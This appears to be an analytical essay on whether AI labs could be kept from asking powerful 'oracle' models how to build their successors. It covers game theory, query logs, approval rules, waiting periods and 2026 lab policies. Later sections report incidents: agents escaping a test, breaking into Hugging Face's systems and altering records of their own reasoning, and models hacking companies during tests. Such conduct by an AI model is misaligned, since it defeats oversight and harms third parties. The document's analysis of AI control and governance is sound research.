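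A discovery that cuts training time by 1% is worth a lot of money to Google, but it hardly changes how soon anyone can build a dangerous agent. If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, the formula for years gained gives a saving of about two days. A developer would need hundreds of these discoveries to save a year or two.

AlphaEvolve's results are short pieces of code that people can read, check and copy, much like answers an oracle might give. But the system found them by testing a great many candidates, most of which were worse. An oracle would have to find the good candidate by reasoning alone, or give people a long list to test. AlphaEvolve is also limited to problems where a computer can score each attempt quickly. Many of the most valuable questions about AI design can't be tested that quickly, because one attempt may mean training a large model for weeks.

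### From present models to a superintelligent oracle

The studies of AI-written ideas measured how often particular models had good ideas, so they don't set a limit on how well a superintelligent oracle could do. An oracle whose ideas worked every time would give the 29-fold gain in the earlier table, and the evidence from Anthropic and Google doesn't rule that out.

The evidence about research itself applies better to an oracle, because how long experiments take depends on chips and people, not on who had the idea. If a superintelligent oracle instantly supplies ideas at least as good as those of human researchers, the bottleneck formula gives a minimum speedup of 1.4-fold if ideas take 30% of research time and 5-fold if they take 80%. METR's findings suggest that labour of all kinds takes more than half of research time, but they do not separate ideas from coding. So the minimum speedup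 could be modest, and the maximum depends almost entirely on how many experiments the oracle can make unnecessary.

Even with perfect ideas, somebody would still have to train the final model, which takes weeks or months on present hardware. A method that made training 1,000 times as efficient would greatly shorten this, but people would first have to find out whether it worked.

How long it takes to put an oracle's answer to use depends on how far the developer trusts it. A careful developer would test each answer on small models, then on larger ones, and look for hidden faults before starting an expensive run, while a careless one could use the answer straight away in its largest training run. Skipping the checks would be more tempting the more reliable the oracle's past answers had been. Checking makes up much of the bottleneck, so the developers who gain the most speed from an oracle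 may be the ones who check its answers least.

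## Whether a lab could hold itself back from asking

Any limit on asking an oracle about AI design has to bind the lab that owns the oracle, which has the most to gain by breaking the limit. A lab that obeys gives up a quick way to improve its models, and it may suspect that its competitors ask such questions every day.

### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs each have an oracle and must decide whether to ask it AI-design questions. Using invented figures, say future AI is worth 100 to the two labs together. They split this equally if they make the same choice, but if only one asks, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 10% if neither lab asks, 25% if one does and 40% if both do, because labs that move faster have less time to test what they build.

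The table shows what each lab can expect, which is its share multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

| | B holds back | B asks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 45, B 45 | A 15, B 60 |
| A asks | A 60, B 15 | A 30, B 30 |

If B holds back, A expects 60 from asking and 45 from holding back. If B asks, A expects 30 from asking and 15 from holding back. Asking is worth 15 more to A whatever B does, and the same goes for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both ask and expect 30 each, although each would expect 45 if neither asked.

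At least one real company seems to see its position this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviewed the document Anthropic filed before it sold shares to the public. By his reading, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without it.

The labs' incentives change if they are more afraid of the answers. If A thought that its own questions would raise the chance of a catastrophe to 44%, asking would be worth slightly less than 45, and A would rather hold back as long as B did too. The labs would then need a reliable way to monitor each other, but no penalties. But labs can judge the danger very differently, and the least worried one would still ask. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz attributes much of the disagreement about slowing AI down to different expectations of how fast it will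 otherwise advance.

### What would make restraint pay

In the original game, a lab gains 15 by asking, so it will hold back if it expects to lose more than 15 in penalties. If an inspector has an even chance of catching it, a fine of just over 30 is enough. If the chance is 1 in 20, the fine has to exceed 300, three times what both labs together stand to earn. No lab could pay that, so penalties are of little use where cheating is hard to detect.

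Labs might also keep each other to a promise without fines. Suppose they face the same choice with every new generation of models, and each lab gives up on restraint for good once it finds out that the other has asked. A lab that cheats gains 15 in the first generation and loses 15 in every later one, because both then get 30 instead of 45. Restraint is the better choice if the lab expects more than one further generation and expects the other lab to find out before the next one. A superintelligent oracle would make both conditions less likely to hold. The other lab might not find out for years, and one answer might be good enough to decide the race, which would leave no later generation to retaliate in.

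A shared delay is less demanding than not asking at all. Both labs may ask their oracles AI-design questions, but neither may use an answer until a fixed period has passed. Suppose the extra testing reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 40% to 25%. Each lab then expects 37.5, which is worse than if neither asked but better than if both asked without waiting. A lab that breaks the rule gains only a short head start. If that head start is worth 55 of the 100 and raises the chance of a catastrophe to 30%, the lab expects 38.5, only 1 more than if it had waited. Even if the lab had only a 1 in 20 chance of being caught, a fine of just over 20 would deter it.

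### Why questions are harder to police than training runs

Governments that want to watch AI development usually start with training runs because the runs are so large. In a framework for legislation published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so an oracle that used a trillion parameters for each token could write a 10,000-token answer with about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. The training threshold would be enough for about 500 million such answers, or about five million if the oracle did a hundred times as much work before each answer.

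Training a leading model also takes many people and thousands of chips running for weeks, but one employee can ask the oracle a question alone in a minute and remember the answer. A model built with the oracle's method will look the same as if someone on the staff had thought of the method.

A forbidden question about training efficiency might stand out in a hospital, but it is easy to hide in an AI lab, where engineers ask their models about code, statistics and chips all day. An AI agent that is told to make a program faster and can consult the oracle may also ask an AI-design question that no employee intended.

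To benefit from most answers, a lab has to test them and then use them in a large training run. Policing what a lab does with an answer is therefore easier than policing what it asks, although an inspector would still need to find out where each new method came from.

### Ways for a lab to bind itself

A written list of forbidden questions takes little effort to write and gives honest employees a clear rule, but the people it restrains can change it. Anthropic published five versions of its main safety policy between September 2023 and February 2026. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a senior safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A list that went through the same process would be hard to change on a whim. But if a competitor pulled ahead, all these people might agree that the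 list had become too strict.

A lab could also require two people to approve each AI-design question. If each wrongly approves 1 in 10 forbidden questions, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1 in 100. Their mistakes probably won't be independent if they have the same employer, own the same shares and fear the same competitor. Anthropic already requires both its chief executive and its safety officer to approve each risk report, which is a useful check on either of them but a weak check on the company.

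Approval by two people is realistic for an oracle that answers a dozen important questions a day, but not for one that everybody uses as an assistant. If a lab's staff and agents produced 10,000 doubtful questions a day, and two reviewers spent five minutes each on every question, the lab would need about 200 full-time reviewers.

Anthropic recommends that, once AI can greatly speed up research, companies restrict what even their chief executives can do with internal models. That would probably require technical controls, since few employees would refuse a direct request from their chief executive.

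Query logs would let others see afterwards who had asked what. Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems, but the company would hold the records. An outsider could hold them instead, or the lab could protect its secrets by sending the outsider only a short digital fingerprint of each entry, which would no longer match if the entry were changed. An inspector who suspected something could then demand the full entry and check it against the fingerprint.

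This proves that the recorded entries are genuine, but not that the log is complete, since someone could run a second copy of the oracle without a log. The entries are also hard to review. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a briefing where Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, discussed a recent case in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Manning said the agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their own reasoning, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable".

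A waiting period before anyone may use an answer gives reviewers time to test it and defenders time to prepare. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable.

How much time a lab loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose the new model makes research twice as fast as the old one did. In a 14-day wait, the lab keeps using the old model and does what the new one would have let it do in 7 days, so it loses a week. If it waited 60 to 90 days, it would lose 30 to 45 days.

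A fixed wait matters more as progress gets faster. If each generation has to help build the next one, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four. Today's labs produce far fewer than 26 generations a year, so a 14-day wait would hardly slow them now, but it would prevent the runaway case in which each model starts on its successor immediately. A lab could get around the limit by making each step slightly too small to count as a new frontier model.

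In *AI*, a newsletter post on the announcement, Parekh (2026) notes that Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. This is sensible, because the wait is supposed to leave time for such work. But it raises the same problem as a safety-only rule, because an answer about safety can also help make the next model more capable. A lab with an oracle might seal the answers until the wait is over and let only outside reviewers read them before then. Otherwise the people who asked could start planning the next model on the first day.

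Inspectors inside the lab could notice things that never appear in a log, such as a team suddenly dropping its old plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun to work with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with much the same access as employees. Parekh compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic gives an idea of how such inspections work in practice. According to Bot Mutiny, the effort took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Because of Anthropic's redactions, METR could publish its conclusions but not most of its best evidence. Inspectors enforcing a ban on AI-design questions would find it even harder to publish their evidence, because showing the public a forbidden answer would spread it.

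Inspectors may also become too friendly with the company they inspect, especially if it can choose them. Anthropic's June framework warned of "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the evaluator who will demand the least. It suggested that a government agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, and that evaluators might have to wait before joining a company they had inspected. Even independent inspectors need the power to stop a lab from going ahead, or the lab can ignore them.

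### How labs use their own models now

Labs already ask their models for help with AI development constantly, but as agents rather than oracles. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, up from the low single digits before the company released its programming tool, Claude Code, in early 2025. By September, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development on models. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it can do most of a task from a brief instruction, while people supervise.

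OpenAI announced that month that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also wrote that it may be wrong to pursue rapid self-improvement, and that the decision should depend on whether people can keep control and on informed democratic choices. Elon Musk had said in March that people were gradually becoming less involved in improving Grok, his company xAI's family of models.

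None of these companies forbids its own staff to ask AI-design questions, even though Anthropic limits the help outsiders can get with some of them. Internal use can also have fewer safeguards. Chan said at the September briefing that labs often use new models before much safety testing and without internal safeguards. Gioino reports that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic acknowledged that when its models hacked three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

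Labs have good reasons to switch safeguards off in a test, since they can't find out how well a model can hack without letting it try. Chan thought the missing safeguards might have contributed to some recent incidents, but he did not name one. Although the incidents concern hacking rather than AI design, they show that labs make exceptions for their own work and can misjudge how safe those exceptions are.

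Anthropic's earlier safety policies committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the most capable models.

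The policy replaced the old promise with two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a model that can dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as necessary until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

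In the two-lab game, these promises amount to holding back when the other lab is far behind or is careful too. They do not cover a close competitor that is careless, which is the case most people worry about. They also depend on knowing what competitors do in private.

Even so, Anthropic did more on its own in November than its policy required. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 people to safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

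This is evidence against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible. But Anthropic chose the terms and can change them, and Parekh says that Amodei described the steps as experiments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the company's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the industry, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals.

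### Company thresholds for automated AI research

The three leading American developers have each described a level of AI research ability at which they would take extra precautions. The table compares Anthropic's policy of February 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

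| Company | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one | More security research, full records of AI development, checks of the model's behaviour, and outside review of risk reports; delay only under the two conditions above |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
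| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI help has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger protection against theft of the model, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
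| Google DeepMind, automation | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same review, with still stronger protection against theft |

Anthropic's threshold is much easier to reach than OpenAI's upper one, but Anthropic promises to do less on reaching it. OpenAI's upper threshold is the only one that calls for a halt. By the time OpenAI reaches it, its models might be improving five times as fast as in 2024, and the company would give up a lot by halting. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is close to Anthropic's reason for changing its policy.

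None of the thresholds forbids a lab from asking its model how to build the next model. They mostly require the lab to guard the model better and watch it more closely while it helps.

Companies also decide for themselves when they have crossed a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its own, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But if a lab and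 an outside reviewer can differ by months over whether AI has doubled the pace of research, a rule that depends on the answer may take effect too late.

### Proposals to slow every lab at once

Because each lab has a reason to ask regardless of what the others do, many people want a limit that applies to all of them. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. It pointed to treaties on medium-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Stokel-Walker quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who called such a slowdown "literally impossible" and doubted that Anthropic really wanted one. The comparison with missiles is weak for questions, because inspectors can't count ideas as they can missiles, but it is better for large data centres.

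In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter requests the ability to slow down without calling for a slowdown, so people who disagree about the danger can support it. But labs could keep asking an oracle for help until somebody decides to use those tools. The signatures may also matter because employees are the people most likely to notice forbidden questions, and a lab that relied on their silence would have trouble if many of them wanted a limit. Anthropic's proposed legislation would protect employees who report such things to the government.

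In his November essay, Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. Instead, he wants the law to require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. As Parekh summarises the plan, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would also have to assess a model's risks before training or internal use, accept outside testing and evaluators, and stop if safety and security fell behind capability. The government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases, which matters for AI-design questions because a lab can use a model to build its successor without ever releasing it.

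Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping the rules meant to restrain it. The criticism has some merit, since an equal wait for everyone would tend to keep the leading companies, including Anthropic, in their present order. However, the plan spares small companies. If the wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own wait does, whichever company was ahead would have to wait most often.

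Competition from China is a more serious difficulty. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If waiting delays each generation by 30 to 45 days, as in the earlier example, and Chinese labs do not wait, the lead would be gone after about four to twelve generations. The lead might last longer if Chinese labs copy much of what American labs do, because they would then slow down too. Amodei wants stricter controls on chip exports for the same reason.

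In September a group of heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which urged governments to manage the risks of AI internationally. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, thought it did not go far enough. Brakel (2026) wrote the institute's reply, *We must pressure AI companies*. He welcomed the leaders' call for an international institution but wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement now, until research has made it safe. He also asked for investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and warned governments not to shield AI companies from liability.

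An immediate limit would not have to wait for a treaty, but Brakel does not define how much self-improvement is too much or how anyone would know that the research was finished. Some of that research may itself require asking an oracle about AI design. Hardware checks might show that a data centre was running a large training job, but they would be much less likely to reveal a single AI-design question among millions of ordinary ones.

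Congress is considering three major proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which is law as of early December 2026. According to Transformer's survey, each would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which might come too late if a lab had already used the model to design its successor. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a rule on AI that builds AI. It would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Anthropic has already told investors that it has met its threshold.
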